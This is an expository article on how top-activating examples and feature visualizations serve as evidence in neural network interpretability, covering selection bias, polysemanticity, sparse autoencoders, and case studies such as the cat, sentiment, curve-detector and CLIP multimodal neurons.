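# Top-activating examples and selected visualizations as evidence in neural network interpretability

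## What a page of top-activating examples shows and what it leaves out

Neural network interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside a network until it performs well, and nobody decides in advance what any one of them is for, so researchers have to find out afterwards. They pick one part of the network, look for inputs that make it respond, and try to name what those inputs have in common. They often present the result as a page of ten or twenty pictures or snippets of text. If the examples all show dogs' heads, say, or all mention one bridge, the page is offered as evidence that this part of the network detects dogs' heads or that bridge.

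A page of top-activating examples is selected evidence. A sorting rule picked the inputs, and somebody picked the part of the network. Such pages are persuasive, and the interpretation they suggest may well be right, but how strongly they support it depends on which inputs and which parts of the network were left out.

### Units, activations and top examples

Most neural networks compute in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given input. Researchers can also take a weighted sum of the activations of all the neurons in a layer. The weights define a direction in activation space, the space whose axes are the neurons, and the sum measures how far the network's state lies along that direction. Here, a *unit* is any part of a network that gives one number per input in this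 way. A unit fires when its activation is above zero, or above a threshold the researcher states. Language models read text as tokens (words or pieces of words), so a unit in a language model has an activation at every token.

To collect top-activating examples, a researcher runs the network over a large collection of text or images, records a component's activation on every input, sorts the inputs by activation, and prints the top ten or twenty. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, calls this the simplest method for explaining what makes a component activate.

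In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) collected top-activating examples for units inside Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's language model. They drew on two public collections of text, The Pile and Common Crawl, and printed representative examples from the top 20 for each unit. They reasonably looked at the top because the units rarely activate, and the strongest activations should be the most extreme instances of whatever the unit responds to. They also collected random examples from lower bands of activation.

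The top 20 examples depend, though, on which text the researchers ran through the model. Templeton and colleagues point out that their text contained none of the user-and-assistant dialogue on which Anthropic had fine-tuned the model, so a unit that responds to such dialogue might not show up clearly. Changing the corpus can also change what a unit appears to mean. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) showed this with neuron 221 of a language model, whose top sentences suggest a different meaning in each dataset.

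Researchers still use the method despite these limitations. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) measures interpretability primarily by how similar a unit's most strongly activating images are to one another. This score measures how coherent the top examples look and doesn't account for weak activations.

### Synthesizing an image instead

For networks that process images there is an alternative to searching a dataset, which is to build the image. The result is a feature visualization. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes the procedure. Start from random noise. Compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels, which gives for every pixel the direction of change that would raise the activation and how steeply it would do so. Nudge all the pixels that way, and repeat. If $a(x)$ is the activation on image $x$ and $\eta$ is a small step size, each round replaces $x$ with

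$$x + \eta \, \nabla_x a(x).$$

Without constraints, this procedure produces an image full of fine-grained noise that strongly activates the unit but resembles nothing in a real photograph. So researchers regularize, adding a constraint to keep the image looking more natural. They may penalize differences between neighboring pixels, or blur the image at each step. They may jitter, rotate and rescale it between steps, so that only patterns robust to small changes survive. Or they may search only among images that a second network, trained on real pictures, can generate. This last method gives the most photorealistic results, but they are also the hardest to interpret, because it is unclear which parts of the picture came from the network under study and which from the second one.

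A synthesized image has one real advantage over a photograph. A photograph of a dog also contains grass, a collar and somebody's shoes, and any of these may merely accompany the thing that excites the unit. In the synthesized image, as Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, argue, everything is there because it made the unit fire more. (With a strong regularizer that is no longer quite true.)

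Optimization generally produces one extreme example, which may show only one facet of what the unit responds to. In one case from *Feature Visualization*, the plain synthesized image for a unit shows eyes and downward curves, and a viewer could reasonably conclude that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. When the optimization also rewards a set of images for differing from one another, some have no eyes and one has upward curves, so fur texture seems a better description. Photographs from the dataset broadly support this description, and they include one of a spoon whose color and texture resemble dog fur.

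### Neurons with several meanings

A page of clean examples is worrying partly because units often have more than one meaning. A unit that responds to one coherent concept is monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated concepts is polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons are easy to find. Olah and colleagues describe one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked that it isn't responding to some subtle quality that cats and cars share, and found that the synthesized images contain whiskers in one place and shiny car fronts in another. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to request web pages) and Korean text. In another small language model, Geva and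 colleagues found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron, according to the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be 1 when two properties are present and 0 when they are absent, and let the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$ store both. The positive part of $h$ recovers the first property, and the positive part of $-h$ recovers the second. This fails only when both properties are present and cancel out. If each occurs independently on 1% of inputs, that happens once in 10,000 inputs, so one number can store two properties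 almost perfectly if both are rare. But if a dataset is ranked by $h$, the top examples contain only the first property and don't reveal that $h$ also stores the second.

Superposition and polysemanticity are different, however. Shi and colleagues note that two properties can lie along perpendicular directions, with no overlap, and still make every neuron polysemantic if those directions sit at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Bricken and colleagues describe another way polysemanticity can arise, using an example in which one on-or-off neuron helps predict the next token. Four situations, A to D, are equally common, and each has its own correct token. If the neuron fires only in A, the network gets A right and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of about 0.8. If it fires in both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens and the loss falls to about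 0.7, so training favors the neuron that fires in both situations.

If single neurons are poor units, perhaps better ones lie along other directions, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding them. It is a small network that researchers train on activation vectors $x$ recorded from the model. Its encoder computes an activation for each of a large set of learned features,

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i,$$

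where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of directions,

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

The matrix $W_e$, the offsets $b_d$ and $b_e$ and the directions $d_i$ are all learned. A *feature* is one direction $d_i$ together with its activation $f_i$. Training minimizes the reconstruction error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ plus a penalty on the sum of the activations $f_i(x)$, so that only a few features fire on any one input. Bricken and colleagues extracted 4,096 features from a layer with 512 neurons. A newer variant, the top-k SAE, keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero; *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a study of robot-control models, uses 2,048 features and lets 64 fire at a time. The training objective does not measure whether a feature means anything to a person, so researchers have to find that out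 afterwards, usually starting with the feature's top-activating examples.

### Which inputs appear for a unit

A unit can look clean in a paper because of the inputs chosen to represent it, the units the authors displayed, or the prompts and experiments they reported. These choices are independent, so a careful author can guard against one kind of selection but not another.

Two quantities help with the choice of inputs. Specificity is how often the concept is present when the unit fires. Sensitivity is how often the unit fires when the concept is present. (Doctors use "specificity" for something else. The quantity meant here is what they call positive predictive value, and what computer scientists call precision.)

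Bricken and colleagues measured the specificity and sensitivity of an SAE feature that responds to Arabic script, which a computer can recognize from its characters. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. The latter share is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where its activation exceeds 5. The feature's sensitivity is less consistent. In a random set of examples, it failed to fire on five instances of the common prefix "al-", and a different feature fired there instead. A page of the top 20 examples would come entirely from the high end of the activation range, where the feature is most specific. It would omit the missed prefixes, because a list of a unit's strongest activations cannot include inputs on which the unit does not fire.

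Suppose a unit fires on 10,000 tokens in a corpus of 10 million, so that the top 20 examples are 0.2% of its firings. Suppose also that the strongest 3,000 firings (30%) concern bridges, and the other 7,000 are a mix of dental advice, cricket scores and legal boilerplate. The top 20 would all concern bridges, and a reader who saw only those would probably call the unit a bridge detector. A random sample of 20 firings would include about six that concern bridges (between four and eight in nearly four samples out of five). The chance that all 20 would concern bridges is about 3 in 100 billion.

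Very different units could have produced the same page. A unit whose 10,000 firings all concern bridges would produce it, but so would a unit with only 20 bridge firings out of 10,000, if those were the strongest. The page is therefore compatible with a specificity anywhere from 0.2% to 100%. It reveals even less about sensitivity. The invented unit catches every token about bridges if the corpus contains 3,000 of them, but misses 95% if it contains 60,000, and the page is identical in both cases. A random sample of the unit's firings wouldn't help here either, since measuring sensitivity requires starting from text about bridges and seeing how often the unit fires. The top 20 examples are evidence only of specificity at the very strongest activations.

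Bricken and colleagues argue that interpreting large activations correctly matters most because they have larger effects on a model's predictions. If bridge firings in the invented unit averaged 5 and the rest averaged 1, bridges would account for 30% of the firings but 68% of the total activation, and "mostly bridges" would be a fair description of what the unit passes on to the rest of the network. The argument is solid for the one-layer model they studied, where a feature's effect on the output is very nearly proportional to its activation. For larger models, they concede that it rests on conjecture and heuristic reasoning. The argument also supports examining the strong part of the range, which may hold thousands of firings, and the top 20 are only the most extreme of these.

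Bricken and colleagues observe that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in their top examples but respond to other things at lower activations, a weakness they saw in their own earlier work. They therefore did not rely on top examples, and instead divided the range from zero to the maximum activation into 11 intervals of equal width and sampled from each. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) instead takes ten examples from each tenth of the activation distribution. Where most firings are weak, intervals of equal width give the rare strong ones far more than their natural share of the sample, which helps show how meaning changes with strength. Sampling by tenths keeps each part of the distribution at its natural weight, so the pooled percentage estimates the specificity of the whole unit.

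### Which units and which experiments appear

A modern SAE has so many units that it is very easy to fill a gallery with showcase features, which are units displayed because their meaning is clear or striking. Ten such features are about a quarter of one percent of the 4,096 that Bricken and colleagues studied. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained has about 34 million features, so even if only one in a million were clear, there would be more than 30 to print.

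Choosing clear units is legitimate, and the better papers disclose it. Bricken and colleagues call the features in their detailed case studies "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze". Templeton and colleagues chose their opening examples, including a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, because straightforward meanings make automated scoring more reliable. Selection is more of a problem in *Feature Visualization*, which shows pictures for random directions in activation space that were, according to the caption, "hand-picked for interpretability". The text reports that random directions often seem interpretable, though less often than neurons do. That may well be true, but the pictures can't be used to estimate how often, because the selection excluded uninterpretable directions.

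Guarding against this can take little effort. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) plots the first four units of its autoencoder to show that they weren't cherry-picked. The inputs are still selected, however, because the plots contain only the top-activating samples. According to the caption, this can create an illusory gap where the weak activations should be. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) addresses the selection of both units and inputs. Two of its authors inspected 30 randomly sampled features per SAE, looking at the top 20 examples for each and at random examples from lower activation ranges. They acknowledge that raters can be overconfident about a unit that is actually polysemantic.

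The choice of experiments is the hardest for a reader to see, because unreported experiments leave no trace in a paper. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is a rare paper that describes such a choice. The study samples features with low to middling firing frequency, but according to its appendix, this was not the original design. An earlier comparison of the most and least stable features had found no difference, because the matching procedure had put both groups into a high-frequency band where almost nothing was clearly interpretable. That was a good reason to change the design, but a reader would still want to know it, and without the appendix the new frequency band would look like an arbitrary technical setting.

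Selection of this sort can also bias a comparison whose results are all reported. Templeton and colleagues observe that a feature could respond consistently to something and still have no function, so examples of what activates a unit don't show that the unit does anything. They therefore relied heavily on steering, which means setting a unit's activation by hand while the model runs and watching how the output changes. In an appendix, they compared steering by SAE features with steering by a simpler method, which takes the difference between average activations on a few positive and negative examples. The simpler method did about as well in two of the seven cases and failed in the other five. But they had picked those cases because feature steering worked in them, so the comparison shows that features sometimes succeed where the simpler method fails, not how often the reverse happens. They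 leave a rigorous comparison to later work.

### A clear unit and the typical unit

Much of the trouble with selected examples goes away once we distinguish the claim that a network contains a clear unit from the claim that its units are typically clear. Cherry-picking doesn't weaken the first claim. If somebody doubts that any unit in a language model tracks Arabic script, a single well-tested feature settles the matter, however many others the researchers passed over to find it. Templeton and colleagues say they present their four opening features to demonstrate that interpretable features exist, and they leave stronger claims to a later analysis of randomly chosen features.

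That argument depends heavily on the word "well-tested", since the invented bridge unit would look clear from its top 20 examples alone. Olah and colleagues set a high standard for testing, with seven lines of evidence about a family of curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1. They start with synthesized images and dataset examples. The dataset examples include moderate activations, which turn out to be less perfect curves or curves at slightly the wrong angle. They also drew artificial curves and recorded the responses, and they rotated real images and saw one neuron stop firing as the next started. Finally, they set weights by hand to rebuild the detector from their understanding of it. They still allow that the neurons might also fire for some other, rare reason.

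All of that evidence concerns curve detectors, and it doesn't show what proportion of neurons in InceptionV1 would hold up under the same scrutiny. Yet the essay also says that the typical neuron (or, in some cases, some other direction) is understandable, citing thousands of hours of studying individual neurons. Experience on that scale deserves some weight, and the authors label their claims speculative, but it isn't a count of how many neurons are understandable. A reader can't tell how the authors came to study those neurons or how many they gave up on.

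Examples of neurons with more than one meaning need the same caution. The neuron that responds to both cats and cars was also selected, and it is famous because it is so strange. It refutes the idea that every neuron has one meaning, but it doesn't show how common such neurons are. Finding that out requires a random sample of all the units. Bricken and colleagues therefore followed their hand-picked case studies with a separate test, in which one author scored features and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activation.

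## The cat neuron and other celebrated single neurons, 2012 to 2021

When Bricken and colleagues ran that blind comparison in 2023, the public had known interpretability mainly through single neurons for more than ten years. The first famous one responds to cats, and the picture its discoverers made from it is much better known than how they found it.

### The cat neuron

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) asked whether a detector for a whole category of things could form in a network trained without labels. They took the idea from neuroscience, where "grandmother neuron" is an informal name for a brain cell that responds to one very specific kind of thing, such as a particular person. At Google, they trained an autoencoder, a network that needs no labels because it learns by reconstructing its input, on 10 million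 still frames, each from a different YouTube video. The network had about a billion connections and trained for three days on 1,000 machines.

"Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning" (2012) found its face neuron by testing every neuron in the network on 37,000 images. Of these, 13,026 showed faces and the rest were random pictures from ImageNet, a large public collection of labeled photographs. For each neuron, the paper tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds between the lowest and highest activation and kept the one that best separated faces from everything else. The best neuron reached 81.7% accuracy. In a second search, with 10,000 cat faces and 18,409 other images, the best neuron reached 74.8%. Each figure is the best of a very large number of tries, and the same images were used both to choose the neuron and to score it.

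A search like that will find something even in a useless network, but Le and colleagues had a good control for this. They ran the same search on the network before training, when its weights were still random, and the best neuron scored 66.0% on cats. Answering "no cat" every time scores 64.8%, so searching alone added about one point, and training added nearly nine more. They also compared each test image directly with 100,000 patches from the training images, and the best patch scored under 68%.

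So the cat neuron was real, but it was a fairly poor cat detector. At 74.8% accuracy, it still made 72% as many errors as always answering "no cat" would. That accuracy is consistent with a neuron that fires for only 28% of the cats and for nothing else, or with one that fires for every cat but is wrong 42% of the time it fires. More than a third of the test images were cats, and in a collection with fewer cats, any false alarms would make up a larger share of the firings.

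Le and colleagues tested the face neuron more closely. They shifted, enlarged and rotated ten faces, and its response was robust. They also removed every training image in which a standard program detected a face, and trained the network again. The best neuron's accuracy on faces fell to 72.5%, so more than half of the original advantage over guessing had depended on faces in the training data. The cat neuron's accuracy on cats was only about two points higher than that. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a score in the low seventies establishes little.

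The researchers made the famous picture with an early form of feature visualization, which required only that the image's squared pixel values add up to a fixed sum. They also printed the test images with the highest activations. These images depend heavily on the test set. For example, the top images for a third neuron, which responds to human bodies, are all black and white because every image in that neuron's test set was.

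*How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000* (Markoff, 2012), the New York Times report, included the picture but not the search for the neuron. The caption calls the picture "an image of a cat that a neural network taught itself to recognize". The article describes the network as having assembled the image itself, and it gives no accuracy for cats. Jeff Dean, one of the researchers, told the newspaper that the network "basically invented the concept of a cat". Google's own announcement, *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.* (Dean and Ng, 2012), stressed that the network had never received an image labeled as a cat. That is true of the training, but the researchers needed 10,000 labeled cat images to find the neuron afterwards.

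### Random directions, and a reply

Le and colleagues compared their neurons with untrained networks and simple templates, but not with random directions in the trained network. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made that comparison in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). If $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations that image $x$ produces in a layer, the top images for neuron $i$ are those with the largest $\langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$, where $e_i$ is the direction that picks out neuron $i$ alone. Szegedy and colleagues replaced $e_i$ with a random direction $v$, which mixes all the neurons, and ranked the images by $\langle \phi(x), v \rangle$.

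They did this first with handwritten digits and then with AlexNet, a well-known image classifier. In both cases, the top images for a random direction resembled one another about as much as those for a neuron. For example, the top digits for one neuron were almost all 2s, and so were those for one random direction. They concluded that single neurons are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations.

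That conclusion goes further than the experiment does. Szegedy and colleagues judged the rows by eye, and some of their descriptions are elastic: one random direction responds to an "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke". With only ten digits to choose from, almost any ranking is likely to put similar shapes at the top. What the experiment does establish is awkward enough for anyone who relies on top examples. If a direction drawn by chance also yields a coherent page, then a coherent page can't show that a neuron is special. (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* later extended the worry to a language model.)

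Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replied with a measurement that took in every unit of a layer. They built a dataset in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of more than a thousand concepts appears: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colors. For each unit $k$ they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of image locations. The locations above the threshold form a mask $M_k(x)$ on each image, and the human labels for concept $c$ form another mask, $L_c(x)$. The score is the area where the masks overlap divided by the area that either one covers, over the whole dataset:

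$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

The score falls if the unit fires outside the concept or doesn't fire where the concept appears, so it reflects both specificity and sensitivity. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector if its best score exceeded 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two masks of equal area need to share only about 8% of that area to pass. They report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

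Human raters also saw the 15 image patches that most strongly activated each unit in an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes, and judged whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted an earlier human annotator's description for 194 of 256 units, or 76%, compared with 126 of 256 in the second layer. They accepted the labels that network dissection had assigned automatically for 71% of those 194 units, or a little over half of the layer. Unlike the cat neuron, these results show what share of a layer's units could be described. But raters saw only top examples, so the percentages measure only how many units look clear when most strongly activated.

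Bau and colleagues then compared the 256 units of that last layer with random directions. They applied a random rotation, which replaces the units with 256 new axes, each a random mixture of the old ones. A rotation loses no information, since the next layer could undo it and leave the network's outputs unchanged. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and partial rotations lowered it gradually. If meaning were equally available in all directions, as Szegedy and colleagues had suggested, the number should have stayed about the same. A longer paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), repeated the full rotation on AlexNets trained on two other datasets and again found a significant drop.

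Both results can be right. A random direction may well have top images that look alike without matching any named concept across a large dataset, and Bau and colleagues measured the match to named concepts. Their test has its own bias, because it counts a direction as tracking nothing if what it tracks is missing from the concept list. Random axes still produced a fifth as many detectors, enough for a small gallery. The longer paper prints the best rotated detectors for five concepts beside the best single neurons.

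In *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied several measures of selectivity to a large set of units in AlexNet and found that the measures gave different estimates. They argue that researchers had disagreed about object detectors partly because they had used different measures.

### The sentiment neuron

The next famous neuron was in a network trained on text. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then fitted a simple classifier to predict whether a review was positive or negative from the units' activations at the end of the review. One unit stood out among those the classifier relied on. On IMDB movie reviews, a threshold on that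 unit alone was right 92.30% of the time, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. They took this to suggest that the unit holds almost all of what the model retains about sentiment.

Radford and colleagues gave much stronger evidence for their sentiment neuron than anybody had offered for the cat neuron. They plotted the unit's final activation across IMDB reviews, not just the extreme ones, and the distribution had two clearly separated peaks. They also printed six reviews colored by the unit's activation at each point, drawn at random from 100 reviews selected for being "high contrast". Most importantly, they fixed the unit at +1 or −1 while the model wrote new reviews, which came out mostly positive or negative to match. One of the "negative" samples opens by calling the product a great little item, but the experiment still shows that the unit affects what the model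 writes.

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) re-examined the claim that a single neuron holds nearly all the sentiment information. Using the published weights, they trained classifiers on four sets of reviews with all the units, all except the sentiment neuron, and the sentiment neuron alone. The table gives the accuracies in percent.

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
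|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the sentiment neuron lowers accuracy by at most 0.7 points, and on one dataset accuracy rises slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest then drew 1,000 random sets of 100 neurons and trained a classifier on each. Most of the sets did better than the sentiment neuron alone. Having 100 neurons gave each set an advantage, but each was only a random 2.4% of the units, and the sentiment neuron supposedly held almost all of the information. The original inference had a gap, because one unit can carry nearly all of the information while many others carry it as well.

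The choice of dataset also mattered. Radford and colleagues compared the sentiment neuron alone with the full set of units on IMDB, where the neuron trails by only 0.8 points. On three of the other datasets, it trails by about three points.

Donnelly and Roegiest also added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test review in the Stanford set. Accuracy with all the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. On IMDB's much longer reviews, one extra word had little effect, but ten lowered accuracy to 50.30%. The final activations evidently depend heavily on the last few words, which fits Radford and colleagues' description of the neuron as a running estimate of local sentiment. This would seldom be visible in ordinary reviews, because few of them end with words that contradict the rest.

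These deletions have limits as evidence. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from the classifier's inputs, not from the language model, so their result concerns where the information is and reveals little about what the model uses. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) raises a more general problem with deleting single neurons. The network trained with the neuron in place, so deleting it afterwards can't show whether having such a selective neuron was beneficial. Even so, other selective neurons have given similar results. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) cites five studies for the finding that a network can lose highly selective neurons and still recognize the concept.

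Other researchers have reproduced the neuron. Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own copy of the model and found a strongly predictive neuron in it, with positive and negative swapped, as Nvidia had in an earlier reproduction. Later work also partly supports the idea that a single number can represent sentiment. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that in a range of more recent language models, one direction in activation space captures most of sentiment, and that intervening on it changes the models' behavior. However, the value along that direction is a weighted sum over many neurons, so no individual neuron has to stand out.

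### Curve detectors at every strength

According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), researchers responded to skepticism about interpretable neurons with several papers that described a few neurons in extreme detail, hoping to establish that at least some neurons detect something understandable. One of these papers was *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), part of the series on InceptionV1 that Olah and colleagues had opened with *Zoom In*.

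"Curve Detectors" explains that it studies curves because most researchers already accepted that early layers detect edges, curves are only a modest step beyond edges, and a computer can draw as many of them as an experiment needs. The paper also acknowledges that not every neuron is meaningful. The family it studies has ten neurons in one layer, and the laborious parts of the work concentrate on one of them, named 3b:379 for its position.

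The neuron fires in 11% of cases, mostly weakly. Cammarata drew images at random from each band of activation, from strongly negative to strongly positive. Without seeing how strongly each image had activated the neuron, he sorted more than 800 of them by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and unrelated images. The images that activated the neuron strongly were curves, as the top examples had suggested. But strong activations are so rare that most of the images he labeled as curves came from the range where the neuron fires weakly or not at all.

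Taken at face value, that is a serious failure of sensitivity. *Curve Detectors* attributes at least part of it to labeling errors, and therefore gives no precision-recall curve (specificity against sensitivity, in the terms used here). The concern is sound. If the neuron did not fire on a million images and the labeler wrongly marked 1% of them as curves, that alone would create 10,000 false misses, easily enough to outnumber the few strong firings. But the neuron's sensitivity on natural images therefore remained unmeasured.

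The researchers instead weighted each activation level by its size as well as its frequency, to estimate roughly how much it contributes to the neuron's total output. Bricken and colleagues later defended their focus on large activations in a similar way. With this weighting, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of 3b:379's output. The other 45% comes from images that Cammarata had put in other groups. The team traced which earlier neurons had driven the response to such images and found that many of the images contained faint curves he had missed. Missed curves plausibly explain much of the 45%, but the tracing isn't independent evidence for this, because it builds its picture from the same inputs that made the neuron fire.

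The artificial stimuli are more convincing. Many of the photographs that activate 3b:379 most strongly show clocks, and someone who saw only these top examples might have called it a clock detector. Simple drawn curves, with no clock in the image, raised its activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. Angles produced a weaker response, which grew as the researchers rounded the corner. The drawings also showed that a barely visible change in a curve's tilt or bend could shift the activation by several standard deviations, a flaw that was not apparent in the photographs.

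Photographs from the dataset sometimes corrected interpretations based on drawn curves. When tested with drawings, neuron 4a:406, in the next layer, seemed to detect upward curves, with puzzling secondary responses at two other angles. The photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant.

The account of the curve family has also passed the rebuilding test that Olah and colleagues listed in *Zoom In*. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) describe the algorithm in detail, having worked it out from the network's weights. The team had expected to need a week for the ten neurons and spent months. They also say they had understood the basics at first glance, which supports taking quick looks at top examples, but this is only one case, and they had picked the family because it looked promising.

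### CLIP's multimodal neurons

In 2005 neuroscientists reported a human neuron that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported similar neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. Its main example was a Spider-Man neuron, which responds to the costumed hero, comic-book drawings of him, spiders and the printed word "spider". Two of the researchers came across it while looking through top-activating examples.

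A few neurons like this could have been flukes in a layer of thousands, so the team checked a sample of 50 from the last convolutional layer. They judged 76% interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%), 18% polysemantic with recognizable parts, and 6% uninterpretable. This was an advance on the gallery because a sample estimates what is typical. However, their general survey of the layer relied on synthesized images, top-activating photographs and the printed words that excited each neuron most, so it provides little evidence about weaker activations.

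One of the more detailed case studies in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* shows why weaker activations matter. The team collected more than 400 images that activated one neuron to different degrees, and labeled them without seeing the activations. The images that activated it most strongly showed flags, country names and other national symbols associated with Africa. At medium strength, which is far more common, the neuron seemed to respond mostly to people's ethnicity. "Africa neuron" is a fair label for the strongest activations, but it hides this more troubling behavior, which the team found only because they had also sampled weaker activations. The team's own label, "East Africa neuron", is also imprecise, since the word that activates the neuron most is "Ghana", the name of a country in West Africa.

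The same procedure gave stronger support for a Donald Trump neuron. The team labeled about 650 images, and more than 90% of those with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Weaker activations included close associates such as Mike Pence. The team also noticed that four images about Black and gay rights had strongly negative activations. Because there were only four, they searched the web for "black rights" and "gay rights", took the first ten results for each without checking the activations, and then measured them. The new images were reliably negative too. Testing an idea on new images like these is much better than looking again at the images that prompted it.

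There was also some evidence that the neurons affect CLIP's behavior. *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's announcement, describes a finance neuron that responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog led CLIP to classify it as a piggy bank. One could predict this mistake from what the neuron responds to, although adding text to a picture also changes many other activations.

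In the same announcement, the researchers report that they could not find a San Francisco neuron despite their best efforts, even though CLIP can often identify a photograph as taken in San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighborhood. They suspect that the information lies along some other direction or in a more complicated arrangement, so even a complete catalog of neurons would leave it out.

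OpenAI did publish such a catalog. Its Microscope website, which went online in April 2020 according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, gained pages for every neuron in one version of CLIP. Anyone who suspected that the Spider-Man neuron was a lucky pick could inspect its neighbors. The catalog is a good answer to the charge of choosing favorable units, but it does much less to address the choice of inputs, because its pages show synthesized images and the photographs that activate each neuron most. The Africa neuron's page, for example, would probably show flags and country names.

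## Synthetic images tested on human viewers and on the network itself

By the time Microscope put synthesized images next to photographs, researchers had spent about a decade making these feature visualizations clearer and more natural. They had not measured whether seeing a unit's visualization helps a person predict what the unit will do. A group in Tübingen, Germany, began to test this in 2020 and found that synthetic images helped somewhat, but less than the group had expected.

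### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, turned the question into a quiz about InceptionV1. The participant sees two photographs, one from the very top of a unit's activation range and one from the very bottom. On either side are reference images for the same unit: nine that activate it strongly and nine that activate it least. The participant has to pick the photograph that belongs with the strong references, and guessing would be right half the time. In some trials the references are feature visualizations, in others they are further photographs from the dataset, and in some there are no references at all. (A unit in these studies is usually a channel, which is one detector that the network applies at every position in an image. Averaging over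 the positions gives one activation per image.)

Ten people who knew such networks took part in the first experiment. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and close to chance with no references, so the synthetic images helped. With photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline, they were right 92% of the time. They also answered 3.7 seconds faster on average and were confident more often than with the synthetic images.

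A second experiment, with 23 people, gave similar results. The 13 participants with no special knowledge of neural networks did about as well as the experts. With nine references of each kind, accuracy was 91% for photographs and 72% for synthetic images. Many papers present a unit with just one strongly activating image, and in that condition accuracy was 73% for a photograph and 64% for a synthetic image.

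Photographs arguably had an unfair advantage because the two images in the question were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that real images are the right test because people usually want to know how a network treats real images. That seems fair, but it means the experiment measures how well a visualization helps people predict the network's behavior on photographs. A synthetic image could still accurately show something that photographs seldom contain.

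The first experiment also provides evidence on whether authors mislead readers by showing their best units. It used 45 units, 36 chosen at random and nine hand-picked for being interpretable, mostly from the examples in *Feature Visualization*. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not statistically significant with either kind of reference. Borowski and colleagues conclude that hand-picking is a minor concern.

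The experiment supports that conclusion only weakly. With only nine hand-picked units and ten participants, it could easily have missed a real difference, and participants scored near 92% with photographs, which left little room for the hand-picked units to do better. The hand-picked units also came from only one branch of the network's layers, while the random ones came from all four. Most importantly, the quiz measures whether people can match images, which is easier than understanding what a unit detects. Participants may notice that two pictures share a color or texture without being able to say what the unit responds to. The researchers admit that they were often surprised when participants found the right answer. A random unit may therefore do nearly as well as a hand-picked one in the quiz and still be much harder to describe.

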